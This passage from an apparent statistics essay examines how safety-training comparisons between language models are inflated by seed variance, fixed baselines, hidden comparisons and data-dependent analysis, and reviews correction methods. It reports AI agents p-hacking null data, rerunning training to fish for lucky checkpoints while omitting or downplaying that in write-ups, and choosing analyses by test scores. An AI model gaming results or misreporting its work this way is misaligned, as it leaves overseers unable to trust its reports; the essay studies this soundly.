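The paper applies a looser standard where it has only one training run. It counts 23 improvements over MAGIC among 27 safety results on three base models, but it repeats training on only one of those models. One of the 23 is a drop from 7.6% to 7.5% on the disguised requests. On the Llama base model, the drop was from 14.7% to 11.8%. If training runs on Llama vary as much as those on the model with three seeds, a difference of that size between single runs has a P value of about 0.09.

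### Resampling one model

Teams that can't retrain often look for a substitute. *SHARD* resampled answers to 50 prompts from two of its seven trained models, and the share of prompts on which the new model gave the more helpful answer changed by only a few percentage points. This estimates only v₅ in the formula. *SHARD* acknowledges that resampling doesn't replace retraining, but a reader who sees the heading "Multi-Seed Sampling Variance" might easily think it does.

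The paper's main significance tests have a similar limit because they don't include variation between training runs. One is a t-test across three equal parts of the prompt set. All three parts went to the same trained model, although the test looks like one with three repeats. Another treats each prompt as an observation, and nearly all of its P values are below 0.001.

The better evidence in *SHARD* comes from training seven models from four families. Helpfulness clearly improved in all but the two Mistral models. Each model came from a separate training run, though no two share a base model. For one Llama model, judges preferred the new answers on 89.7% of prompts and the old ones on 9.1%, a gap that no plausible seed effect would reverse.

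Retraining instead of using the shortcut may also have been practical. Fine-tuning the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, took 4.85 hours on four graphics processors, so four more runs would have taken less than a day. Retraining all seven models would have taken more computing time, but retraining one or two would have been enough to estimate v₂.

### Treating the baseline as fixed

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained their own guard model, which reads requests and responses and flags harmful ones, from three seeds at each of three sizes. They compared its average F1 score, which rewards catching harmful items without raising false alarms, with the score of an earlier guard model, GuardReasoner. The gains were 1.21, 1.76 and 0.96 points, each with a P value of 0.0123 after Holm's correction for three tests.

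The test treats GuardReasoner's score as a fixed number, as the paper states. But that score also came from a trained model, and another run might have scored higher or lower. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the average of three new runs has variance s²/3. If the baseline varies equally, its single run adds s², for a total of 4s²/3. The variance is then four times as large, so the standard error doubles and the test statistic halves.

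Recalculated this way, the three P values are about 0.024, 0.016 and 0.020, and Holm's correction raises all of them to 0.048. The gains are still significant, but only just. If the baseline varied twice as much as the new system, the uncorrected P values would be between 0.05 and 0.07, and none of the gains would be significant after the correction.

A fixed baseline is the right choice for deciding whether to replace the particular GuardReasoner model someone already uses, but not for claiming that the new training method is better than the old one. Three more runs of the old method would have allowed a fair test of that claim, provided the team reported all of them and didn't pick the best seed for the new method.

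The variation in *REALGUARD* is small partly because the overall score averages results across three tasks and many benchmarks. For the largest model, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.12 points for the overall score but 4.08 points on the 239 harmful requests from HarmBench alone. Seeds that do better on one benchmark often do worse on another, and these differences partly cancel out in the average. A claim about one benchmark therefore needs more runs than a claim about the average, and Liu and colleagues sensibly test only the average.

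### With only one run

A developer of a very large model may be able to pretrain it only once, and a small team may have money for only one post-training run per method. Such a team can't estimate how much results vary between runs of the same method, so on a strict view of error control it can't test a claim about the methods. It can still test whether its two checkpoints differ, and say that this is what it tested.

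Under Greenland's approach, the team can still report P-values for several assumptions about how much training runs vary. For the 4-point difference, P is 0.02 if runs don't vary, 0.07 if their standard deviation is 1 point, 0.31 if it is 2.5 points and 0.50 if it is 4 points. A reader who has retrained similar models can then use the P-value for the most realistic assumption.

A hierarchical model would estimate the variation from other teams' repeated runs, giving more weight to similar models and metrics. This would make good use of expensive experiments such as the 150 models. But existing estimates range from about a tenth of a point to more than 4 points, depending on the metric, and a borrowed figure at either end of that range would decide the result by itself. Two or three extra runs on the team's own models would be weak evidence about the variation, but they would at least show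 whether a new seed can produce a 4-point difference.

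## How unreported comparisons inflate a result

Extra training runs help only if the team reports all of them. Suppose a team trains five models with method A, tests each one, and publishes only the safest alongside a single model trained with method B. Readers see one model per method and a difference between them. The other four runs are unreported comparisons, which are comparisons a team made, or would have made if the data had looked different, but didn't report.

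### The best of five runs

Assume that A and B are equally safe on average, and that harm rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as in the earlier example. If Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x, five independent draws all fall below x with probability Φ(x)⁵. The largest of the five therefore averages 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and the smallest averages 1.163 below it. The safest of five runs of A has an expected advantage of

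1.163 × 2.5 = 2.9 points

over a single run of B, although the methods are equal. The best of two runs would gain 1.4 points and the best of ten 3.8.

A real team would pick the run with the lowest measured harm rate, so it would also select for luck with the prompts. If each run were tested on 500 fresh prompts, the winner's measured advantage would average 3.2 points. About 2.6 of those points would come from the checkpoint itself and recur on new prompts, while the other 0.6 would disappear. The winner is therefore a sensible model to release, but a new model trained with A should have none of the advantage.

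Under the usual test, which ignores variation between runs, a difference becomes significant at about 3.4 points. If the two methods were equal, this test would produce a significant result in A's favor about 20% of the time with one run per method, and about 48% of the time with the best of five runs of A.

### Ten places to choose

A safety comparison involves many choices besides the seed, and a team could justify changing most of them.

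| Choice | What the team could try | A reason it could give |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Train again with a new seed | The first run looked unstable |
| Checkpoint | Use the model from an earlier point in training | Later ones had begun to overfit |
| Prompt subset | Drop some of the prompts | They were ambiguous or repeated |
| System prompt | Add or remove standing instructions | Real products use them |
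| Temperature | Sample answers with more or less randomness | It matches normal use |
| Judge | Switch models or reword the judge's instructions | It agrees better with people |
| Metric | Count severe harms only, or any harm in ten answers | It is closer to the real risk |
| Benchmark | Test on another set of requests | It is newer or broader |
| Baseline | Compare with another version of the old method | It is the published version |
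| Stopping point | Add prompts or runs after a near miss | More data is better |

Kosch and Feger (2025) warn in *Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion paper, that researchers who use language models to analyze data can keep rewording a prompt until the output supports their hypothesis. Readers see only the last version. Kosch and Feger recommend that researchers preregister their prompts and document later changes. A safety team that rewords its judge's instructions after seeing the harm rates has the same problem.

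These choices distort the comparison most when the team treats the two methods differently. If it published the best of five runs for both A and B, the expected advantage from picking the best run would cancel out. More often, researchers have reason to keep adjusting their own method while running the older one once with its default settings.

### Twenty comparisons of equal methods

The 34% chance of a false positive among eight benchmarks came from a general formula. If the methods are equally safe, the P values of m independent comparisons all stay above α with probability (1 − α)^m, so the probability of at least one false positive is

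1 − (1 − α)^m.

For α = 0.05 and m = 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But half of all false positives favor the old method, and those don't help a team promoting A. The chance of a false positive in A's favor is 2.5% per comparison, so the chance of at least one in 20 comparisons is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%.

| Independent comparisons | At least one P value below 0.05 | At least one that favors A |
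|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

Reaching 20 comparisons is easy because the options multiply. Two judges, two system prompts and five seeds make 20 versions of the same comparison. If each of the ten choices in the table above had two options, there would be 1,024 versions.

### Why related comparisons inflate less

Those 20 versions would not be independent. A second judge labeling the same responses will agree with the first on most of them, so a comparison that favored A by luck will probably favor A again.

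To see how much this matters, suppose that every pair of comparisons has the same correlation r. We can then write each test statistic as a shared part and a part of its own:

zᵢ = √r × G + √(1 − r) × eᵢ,

where G and all the eᵢ are independent draws from the standard bell curve. Choosing among the comparisons can't change G, so the team gains only from the second part. The best of 20 independent statistics averages 1.87, but with r = 0.8 the average falls to √0.2 × 1.87, or 0.84. The chance of at least one significant result in A's favor falls from 40% to about 21% when r is 0.5, and to about 11% when r is 0.8. That is still more than four times the nominal 2.5%.

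A familiar example is a team that tests after each of five equal batches of prompts and stops as soon as P is below 0.05. Its false-positive rate is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each test reuses all the earlier data.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, apply the same reasoning to companies that privately test several versions of a model and submit the best. They calculate that 27 related versions require the same significance cut-off as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the versions' scores are correlated.

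That correlation is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen trained a family of closely related models and tested them on two benchmarks. When they pooled the questions, the correlation between models was 0.90. For the average of the two benchmark scores, which is what a leaderboard would rank, it was only 0.46. One benchmark had 1,319 questions and the other 14,042, so the smaller one contributed 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the models agreed much less on that benchmark. The correlation also depends on what would change if the test were repeated. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, it rose to 0.92. So a safety team whose checkpoints get the same result on most prompts can't conclude from this alone that picking the best checkpoint would inflate its score only slightly.

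### One analysis can be enough

So far, the team has run several comparisons and reported only some of them. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can have the same problem after running only one comparison.

Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis. A researcher who preregisters fixes φ before seeing y. A researcher who fishes computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do neither. These researchers run one test, but they would have made different choices if the data had been different, so the test is T(y; φ(y)).

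Suppose the safety team sorts the harmful responses into ten categories, such as weapons and fraud, and charts the results. The widest gap is in weapons. The team knows of a good reason why A should help most with weapons, so it tests only that category and honestly reports the one P value it calculated. It would probably have found a good reason to test fraud instead if the widest gap had been there. If the categories are independent and equally large, the widest gap will usually have the smallest P value, so the false-positive rate is about 40%, the same as if the team had run all ten tests and reported the best.

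Choosing an analysis based on the data can inflate a result even when the researcher is honest. In one of Gelman and Loken's examples, psychologists linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The result for American participants became significant after the psychologists dropped two survey questions that had proved unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken say such decisions may make perfect sense but still depend on the data. They also describe a mistake that a team comparing judges could easily make. A researcher with several reasonable measures may infer, perhaps correctly, that the one with a significant result is the least noisy, and then wrongly draw conclusions from that measure alone.

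Daryl Bem, a psychologist who reported evidence of extrasensory perception, answered this kind of criticism by saying he had stated his hypothesis in advance. He had predicted that people could sense the future position of erotic pictures, and they beat chance on those pictures but not on others. Gelman and Loken don't dispute his account, but they reply that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. If people had done significantly worse than chance, or if men had succeeded with one kind of picture and women with another, those results could also have fit Bem's theory. "A makes models safer" is just as flexible, since it fits a lower overall harm rate, fewer severe harms, or better behavior in long conversations.

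Gelman and Loken acknowledge that it might seem unfair to criticize researchers for analyses they never ran. Like Mayo and Hand, they answer that a P value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. This seems right, but it leaves the size of the problem unknown, because some teams would have run the same test whatever they saw. Gelman and Loken also say that having many possible comparisons matters much less when true differences and samples are large and measurements are precise. For example, a method that cuts the harm rate from 40% to 2% doesn't need a lucky choice of judge to look safer.

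### Running the analyst again

An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs code to carry out a task. An experimenter can wipe its memory and give it a different dataset to see which test it would choose, which is impossible with a human researcher.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a trial of an employment program with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at two dates. They simulated the program to have no effect on any outcome, then gave the data to agents and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding." Claude Opus 5.5 reported P at or below 0.05 on 54% of datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%.

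When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on fresh data without effects, 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, so the tests themselves worked properly. The inflation came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data. By the formula above, a 54% false positive rate corresponds to about 15 independent comparisons, and a 98% rate to about 76. Even 18 independent outcomes would yield at least one false positive only 60% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna probably also searched through subgroups or ways of specifying the statistical model.

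Gunsilius and colleagues then reset the agent and gave it random tenths of the same data. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of runs when that analysis looked at least as significant as before, and in 0.3% when it looked less significant. This directly measures how much the choice of analysis depends on the data, which Gelman and Loken could only infer. Gunsilius and colleagues use such frequencies to correct the reported P value.

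In another of their experiments, the agent resembled the honest researcher. They asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. It limited itself at the start to six survey questions and logged the further regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision." It then picked the question with the clearest estimate. In repeated runs, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was at least as significant as the original one.

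The results depend on the task as well as on the request for something compelling. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported significance on 74% of the simulated datasets, but it showed almost no tendency to choose significant results on data from a well-known study of minimum wages. There it said that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." It sometimes recognized the study, but its behavior barely changed when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data. Because the evidence comes from economic and social data, it shows how an analyst can produce false findings but not how often safety teams do.

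### Selection among trained models

The evidence on model development is closer to the safety team's situation, although it also concerns performance more than safety. Yang and Chen cite a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, who documented that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, on a platform that sets models against each other, and released the best. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores independent, the highest score would average about two standard deviations above the mean. The gain would be smaller if the variants were related. Meta was selecting among finished models by their scores on a general leaderboard, not by their harm rate.

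Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a closer case because it involved a claim about a training method. They summarize Owen's longer report of the same title (2026) on InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a technique for the later stage of training that would beat a strong existing one. Both agents struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset.

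This is the best-of-five calculation in practice. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. Once Epoch excluded these gains, Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had reported for their own method. The same selection would work at least as well on harm rates, but InnovationEval didn't measure them.

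An agent can also select results because of how its developers built it. Researchers normally tune a method on training and validation data and keep a separate test set for one final check. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that run experiments and write papers about them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They took five clearly ranked candidate experiments, then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. A system that ignored test data would have made the same choices as before, but The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, up from none before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%.

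Luo and colleagues also offered the systems 20 benchmarks of varying difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the benchmarks listed first. The task in all these experiments was to classify strings of colored shapes, and the systems used models that are now old. But a safety team that lets an agent choose its benchmarks or checkpoints could have the same problem.

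None of these studies measures how often researchers hide unfavorable results when comparing safety-training methods. Safety papers do leave comparisons out. For example, Del Pinal and colleagues reported results for six of their nine Qwen3.5 models, but that doesn't show that the results influenced which models they reported.

### Agents that gave up good results

Agents don't always choose the most favorable result. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes one that was selecting training data to make a model follow instructions better. A trained version scored 0.52 on a sample of 50 prompts, compared with 0.47 for the original model on the full set of 541. The 0.05 gain was smaller than the small sample's standard error of 0.07. The agent then tested the trained version on the full set, found that training had made the model worse, and rejected the apparent improvement.

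In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues asked agents to answer the main research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. One question concerned chatbot personas, a topic close to safety training. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but rejected them after running their own experiments and reported the negative results. According to a *Nature* news story, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the system also caught its own fabrications and didn't try to game its evaluation.

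This is good evidence that agents don't always hunt for positive findings, but it doesn't show that their conclusions are reliable, because Kirgis and colleagues found that the experiments used small datasets and had little statistical power. The agents had presented weak negative results as substantive findings, and the human authors rejected both papers. A safety team that relied on such work could wrongly conclude that a useful method does nothing.

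Many errors in agents' papers also seem to come from carelessness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. The papers came from a wider benchmark, in which the automated judge almost never found overt cheating, such as results written directly into the code.

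A reader who has only the finished paper can seldom tell whether its results were selected after the test scores were known. Luo and colleagues gave a language model 200 research projects, half of which reported results selected in this way. When the model had only the paper, it correctly flagged 32% of the selective projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. When it also had the code and the full log of experiments, it correctly flagged 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

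## Correcting a result when the number of comparisons is unknown

A reader who suspects hidden comparisons can't use Bonferroni's or Holm's correction, because both require the number of tests. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, addressed the same problem for whole studies. On the most extreme view he considered, journals contain the 5% of studies that are false positives, and researchers' file drawers contain the other 95%. Because nobody can count the unpublished studies, Rosenthal calculated how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn the published findings. A reader can then judge whether that many are likely to exist.

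His calculation adds up the studies' z values and divides by the square root of the number of studies. If X hidden studies have an average z of zero, n published ones stay significant in a one-sided test as long as

(sum of published z values)/√(n + X) ≥ 1.645.

The 500-prompt comparison of A and B has a z of 2.33. With one hidden study, the pooled z is 2.33/√2 = 1.648, which is barely significant, and with two it is no longer significant. If we add the second team's 200-prompt study, which has a z of 1.47, the pooled result stays significant with up to three hidden studies.

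The weak point is the assumption that hidden studies average zero. If researchers hid them because B did better, their average would be below zero. A single hidden study with a z of −0.5 would overturn the 500-prompt result.

### How many tries the result survives

The safety team's hidden tries are also alternative versions of one comparison, not separate studies to be pooled, and the team published the best version. So we should ask how good the best of k versions would look if the two models were equally safe.

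Only a difference in A's favor would help the team, so the relevant P value is the one-sided 0.0099. By the earlier formula for independent comparisons, the chance that the best of k looks at least this good is

1 − (1 − 0.0099)^k.

This is 4.8% for five comparisons and 5.8% for six. The result is therefore significant at the usual 5% threshold with up to five comparisons, including the published one, but not with six.

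That isn't many, given how quickly a team's options multiply. But the difference needed for significance grows slowly with the number of tries. With 500 prompts per model, a difference of 4.8 points would remain significant after correcting for 20 independent tries, and 6.7 points would be enough for 1,024. Not knowing k therefore matters most for moderate differences like this one.

The count of five still does not account for variation between training runs, because it uses the same standard error as the original P value. If harm rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the one-sided P value is about 0.036, and the result is no longer significant after correcting for two comparisons. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, the result is not significant even if the team made only one comparison.

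### When the tries resemble each other

Yang and Chen extend the calculation to related tries. In their setting, a company scores k private variants of a model and submits the best to a public leaderboard, where it appears next to a rival. The published margin is

M = max(S₁, …, S_k) − S_rival,

where each S is a model's score. They test the hypothesis that none of the k variants is truly better than the rival. A large margin is most likely under this hypothesis when every variant is exactly as good as the rival, so they calculate the P value for that case.

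As with the correlated comparisons above, each variant's luck has a part G that all of them share and a part of its own. For a given G, the separate parts are independent, and the chance that the best standardized margin exceeds z is

1 − Φ((z − √r × G)/√(1 − r))^k.

Averaging this over G gives the P value for the best of k variants. The correlation between two variants' margins is r. It is 0.5 even when the models' scores are independent, because every margin subtracts the same rival's score.

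Yang and Chen then turn the formula around. For each correlation that a reader might assume, they find the largest k at which the result would still be significant, and they call the resulting line a sensitivity curve. For the comparison of A and B, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation between two margins | Tries the result survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 10 |
| 0.86 | At least 27 |
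| 1 | Any number |

The reader has to assume a minimum correlation between the variants, not an average one. Twenty near-copies and one very different variant would have a high average correlation, but the different variant would still give the team a second chance at a lucky score.

Readers can't tell from the curve how many variants the team tried, because a z of 2.33 could come from a single planned comparison or from the best of 40. At a correlation of 1, even the distribution of the margin is the same for every k, since identical variants all get the same score.

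Yang and Chen use Meta's 27 variants of Llama 4 as their reference case and assume that each variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's. The 27 variants are then equivalent to about 19 independent tries if their scores correlate with each other at 0.42, 14 at 0.56, 9 at 0.71 and 5 at 0.86. The z value needed for significance is 1.64 without selection, but selection raises it to between 2.31 (at a correlation of 0.86) and 2.77 (at 0.42). With Bonferroni's correction, it is 2.90 whatever the correlation. A result with a z of 2.33 would be significant only at a correlation of 0.86.

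### The audit of a leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They examined 394 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, each pair from two different developers. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant even before correction for selection. The median z was 0.17.

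Adjacent models in a ranking of 395 are bound to have similar scores, so models far apart in the ranking may still differ clearly. But the audit does show that the order of adjacent models usually means nothing, whether or not anyone selected the best of several variants.

Hidden selection could matter only for the other three pairs. When Yang and Chen assumed 27 variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, two of these pairs were no longer supported. The third was outside the formula's valid range, though it passed Bonferroni's correction.

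The top-ranked model, one of the two, had a z of 2.61, which would remain significant after correcting for 27 tries only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69. Allowing for uncertainty in the other quantities Yang and Chen estimated raises the required correlation to 0.85. The highest minimum correlation they measured in any of 12 public families of related models was 0.79, but a developer's private variants could be more alike than that. On the leaderboard's second version, a claim with a z of 3.01 remained significant after all their corrections.

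### From leaderboards to harm rates

These leaderboards mainly rank models on capabilities, such as general knowledge and school mathematics. The formula doesn't depend on what a score measures, so it could also apply to harm rates, but only if several conditions hold.

The team must fix the set of variants before it sees any benchmark results, but may then choose among them however it likes. It must also fix the comparison model, since picking the worst of several B models would add a second source of selection. The harm rates must come from enough harmful responses for the bell curve to describe their errors.

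The reader also needs a plausible correlation for the harm rate itself, and that correlation may depend on the kind of training. Yang and Chen trained several families of variants and measured the correlation between the variants' average scores on two capability benchmarks. The median was between 0.42 and 0.58 in families that learned from example answers, but 0.81 in one that learned from preferences between answers. Developers use both kinds of training for safety. A reader can't measure the correlation among variants that a team never released.

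The last condition is that the claim must be about finished models, because Yang and Chen test whether some variant is truly better than the rival. In the earlier example of two equally safe methods, a team that published the best of five runs of A against one run of B found a significant advantage for A about 48% of the time. Raising the threshold to allow for five independent tries lowers this only to about 41%. In nearly all of these cases, the chosen checkpoint really is safer than its rival, but it would be wrong to conclude that method A is safer than method B.

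### Replaying the analyst

If an AI agent chose the analysis, a reader with access to the agent and the data can replay the agent instead of guessing how it searched. Gunsilius and colleagues used such replays to measure an agent's selection, and the replays also give a corrected P value.

Suppose the agent's original analysis gave a P value of u. The researchers rerun the program that calculated it on many random subsamples of the data and sort the subsamples into a favorable group, where P is at most u, and an unfavorable group, where P is larger. They then restart the agent with its original instructions on one subsample at a time. The agent chooses the original analysis again in a share a₁ of the replays on favorable subsamples and a share a₀ of the replays on unfavorable ones.

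The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, a valid P value falls at or below u in a share u of all datasets. The agent chooses this analysis in a₁ of those datasets and in a₀ of the rest. So among all the datasets on which it would report this analysis, the share with a P value of u or less is

u × a₁/(u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀),

and this is the corrected P value. If the agent is equally likely to choose the analysis either way, a₁ equals a₀ and the P value doesn't change. Otherwise, the correction multiplies it by the ratio of a₁ to the agent's overall rate of choosing the analysis.

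In the study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again on 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones. The correction raised the P value from 0.012 to 0.030. If the safety team's agent had chosen its comparison with the same frequencies, the two-sided P value of 0.020 would rise to about 0.047, which is still fair evidence. With the frequencies from the simulated employment program, 10.1% and 0.3%, it would rise to about 0.40, which is almost no evidence.

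The correction worked well in the simulations. On 99 datasets with no real effects, it cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant results from 98% to 5.1%. On 102 datasets that Gunsilius and colleagues built from three published studies, with treatments that could not have any effect, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%.

Part of this success comes from a cautious rule that counts a result as not significant if the agent never chooses its original analysis again in 640 replays, which leaves nothing to estimate. This happened on 19 of the 99 simulated datasets. Such caution also reduces the test's power to detect real effects. When the employment program had a real effect that a planned test would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test was significant 49.5% of the time. For a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%.

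Agents sometimes correct their own P values, but they count only the analyses they happened to run. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied Holm's correction, which raised its P value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The 26 analyses also left out some that the agent chose in at least a quarter of its replays. The replay correction gave a much smaller P value, 0.053, because the agent's choice of this analysis depended only moderately on the result.

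A safety team could use replay if an agent had chosen which judge, metric or group of prompts to report. The team would give the agent the recorded responses to random subsets of the prompts. But a tenth of 500 prompts is only 50, with about three harmful responses from A and five from B, too few for the usual P value to be reliable. The method also assumes that the agent favors good results about as strongly on small samples as on the full data. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that if it doesn't, more replays can't fix the mismatch.

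Replaying an agent that also trains models would take far more computing time. Each agent in Epoch AI's test of research ability had 3,000 hours of GPU time, so 640 replays would take about 1.9 million hours. The method also relies on the agent to describe its analysis truthfully, but both agents in that test played down or left out their repeated runs.

### Varying the analysis instead of the data

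*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) describes an "agentic bootstrap", which has many agents analyze the same dataset, records every analysis they try and shows where a published result falls among their results. The m-value is twice the share of these analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the published one in the same direction. A small m-value means that few defensible analyses would have given a result that extreme.

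They spent about $100 testing this on the immigration question, which 42 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same survey data. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took on the views of a supporter of immigration, an opponent or a neutral analyst. The agents tried about 6,000 analyses, and 4,392 passed a quality check and a review by another AI model. The middle 95% of the z values ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strong negative effect or a significant positive one.

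Of the 897 human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been typical of the agents' set. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, and it may be. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because the researchers used different methods.

Any m-value depends on the set of analyses behind it. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set with another company's agent, and the two sets put 93% of the human analyses on the same side of 0.05. Gunsilius and colleagues object that adding agents with more extreme opinions could make an unusual result look ordinary, even if the data and the result stayed the same. When they repeated the experiment with newer models, the original pattern appeared again with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but no agent using Claude Sonnet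 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result that matched its assigned opinion.

The two methods can disagree because they measure different things. GPT-6-Luna's immigration result had an m-value of 0.23, so it was ordinary among the analyses that agents tried. But replay showed that the agent was more likely to choose that result when its P value was low.

Miao and colleagues suggest extending their method to evaluations of AI models, where a conclusion can depend on the benchmark or metric. The safety team could rescore its responses with every combination of judge, metric and prompt subset. If most combinations gave a difference of about 4 points, readers would know that the team hadn't picked one that exaggerated the difference. They still wouldn't know whether A is safer, because every combination would use the same responses from the same two checkpoints, and a lucky set of responses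 could favor A in all of them.

### Search that a count can't describe

Yang and Chen exclude variants that a team creates in response to benchmark results. This is a serious limitation because developers routinely look at a model's failures and change the next version to fix them.

Suppose a team writes standing instructions for model A, with a paragraph on each of ten kinds of harm. It writes two versions of every paragraph and tests both complete sets on the same 500 prompts, 50 for each kind of harm. All the versions actually work equally well. For each kind of harm, the team keeps the paragraph that scored better, then calculates the overall harm rate from the results it already has.

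If the team had published the better of the two complete sets of instructions, luck would have lowered A's measured harm rate by about 0.7 points on average. Choosing paragraph by paragraph lowers it by about 2.2 points, as much as picking the best of 17 independent tries. A reader who learned that the team had run two evaluations would correct for two tries, which is far too few. The team effectively chose among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of instructions, most of which it never tested as a whole.

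Replay can account for this kind of search when an agent does all of it, because the agent would search again on every subsample. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the person wrote the instructions without regard to the data, so replay can't account for a person who reads the agent's first answer and rewrites the request. If a researcher asked for three analyses in different words and kept one, replaying the last request would measure the agent's selection but not the researcher's. Most safety papers still involve many such choices by people.

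### What a conditional guarantee is worth

These methods can still support a limited claim with a controlled error rate. The safety team's claim would be that its two checkpoints differ, provided that it made at most five comparisons, none guided by earlier results. If a team keeps within those limits and the rest of the statistical model is right, its false-positive rate is at most 5%. The claim can also be refuted, because a log showing a sixth comparison would remove the guarantee.

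Mayo's severity standard requires more than this, because it depends on the procedure the team actually used. The sensitivity curve describes what would be true of various procedures, but the reader doesn't know which one the team followed.

In Greenland's terms, the number of tries, their correlation and the absence of feedback are auxiliary assumptions, and readers can't check any of them from the published data. He favors showing how a result changes under different assumptions, as the curve does. He would resist Yang and Chen's word "certified" for a result that passes at one assumed correlation. They do, however, make every verdict conditional on the assumed number and correlation of variants, and they never call a claim refuted.

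Greenland's reading fits the comparison of A and B better. The result survives either five tries or more than 27, depending on the correlation, and a reader has no good way to choose between those figures. The threshold still helps a reader discount weak results. For example, a two-sided P value of 0.04 fails at the third independent try, and few teams could honestly say they had looked at their data only twice.

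## Benchmarks that disagree and harms too rare to detect

If the safety team plans a single comparison, trains enough models with each method and hides nothing, its P value is correct, but only for the outcome it chose to measure. A different outcome might favor the other method, and a harm might be too rare for the test to detect.

### Eleven models and four rankings

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) cataloged 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents and ran 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks at a user's request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules to meet a performance target.

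To see whether the four rankings agree, Li and colleagues calculated Kendall's W. With m benchmarks and n models, we add up each model's m ranks, and S is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. Then

W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models identically and 0 if all the totals are equal. Li and colleagues found W = 0.10 and P = 0.94, and called the rankings "essentially unrelated."

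That is more than this test can show. It covers only 11 models, because usage limits kept Llama 4 Maverick from finishing AgentHarm. With m = 4 rankings, W averages 1/m = 0.25 if the rankings are unrelated, and it must reach about 0.46 for P to fall below 0.05. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is about 0.28 when W is 0.46. If the true correlation were 0.2, W would average about 0.40 and the test would usually miss the agreement. The large P value is therefore compatible with either no agreement or a modest amount.

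One of the benchmarks, InjecAgent, also hardly ranked the models, because ten of the 11 never fell for an attack and the other did so once in 50 cases. Li and colleagues had already switched to a harder version of the test because most models scored close to zero on the standard one. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19 and a P value of about 0.67. This result still shows no sign of agreement, but it is closer to what chance would produce on average.

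The scores of individual models are much better evidence that the benchmarks disagree. Higher percentages are less safe:

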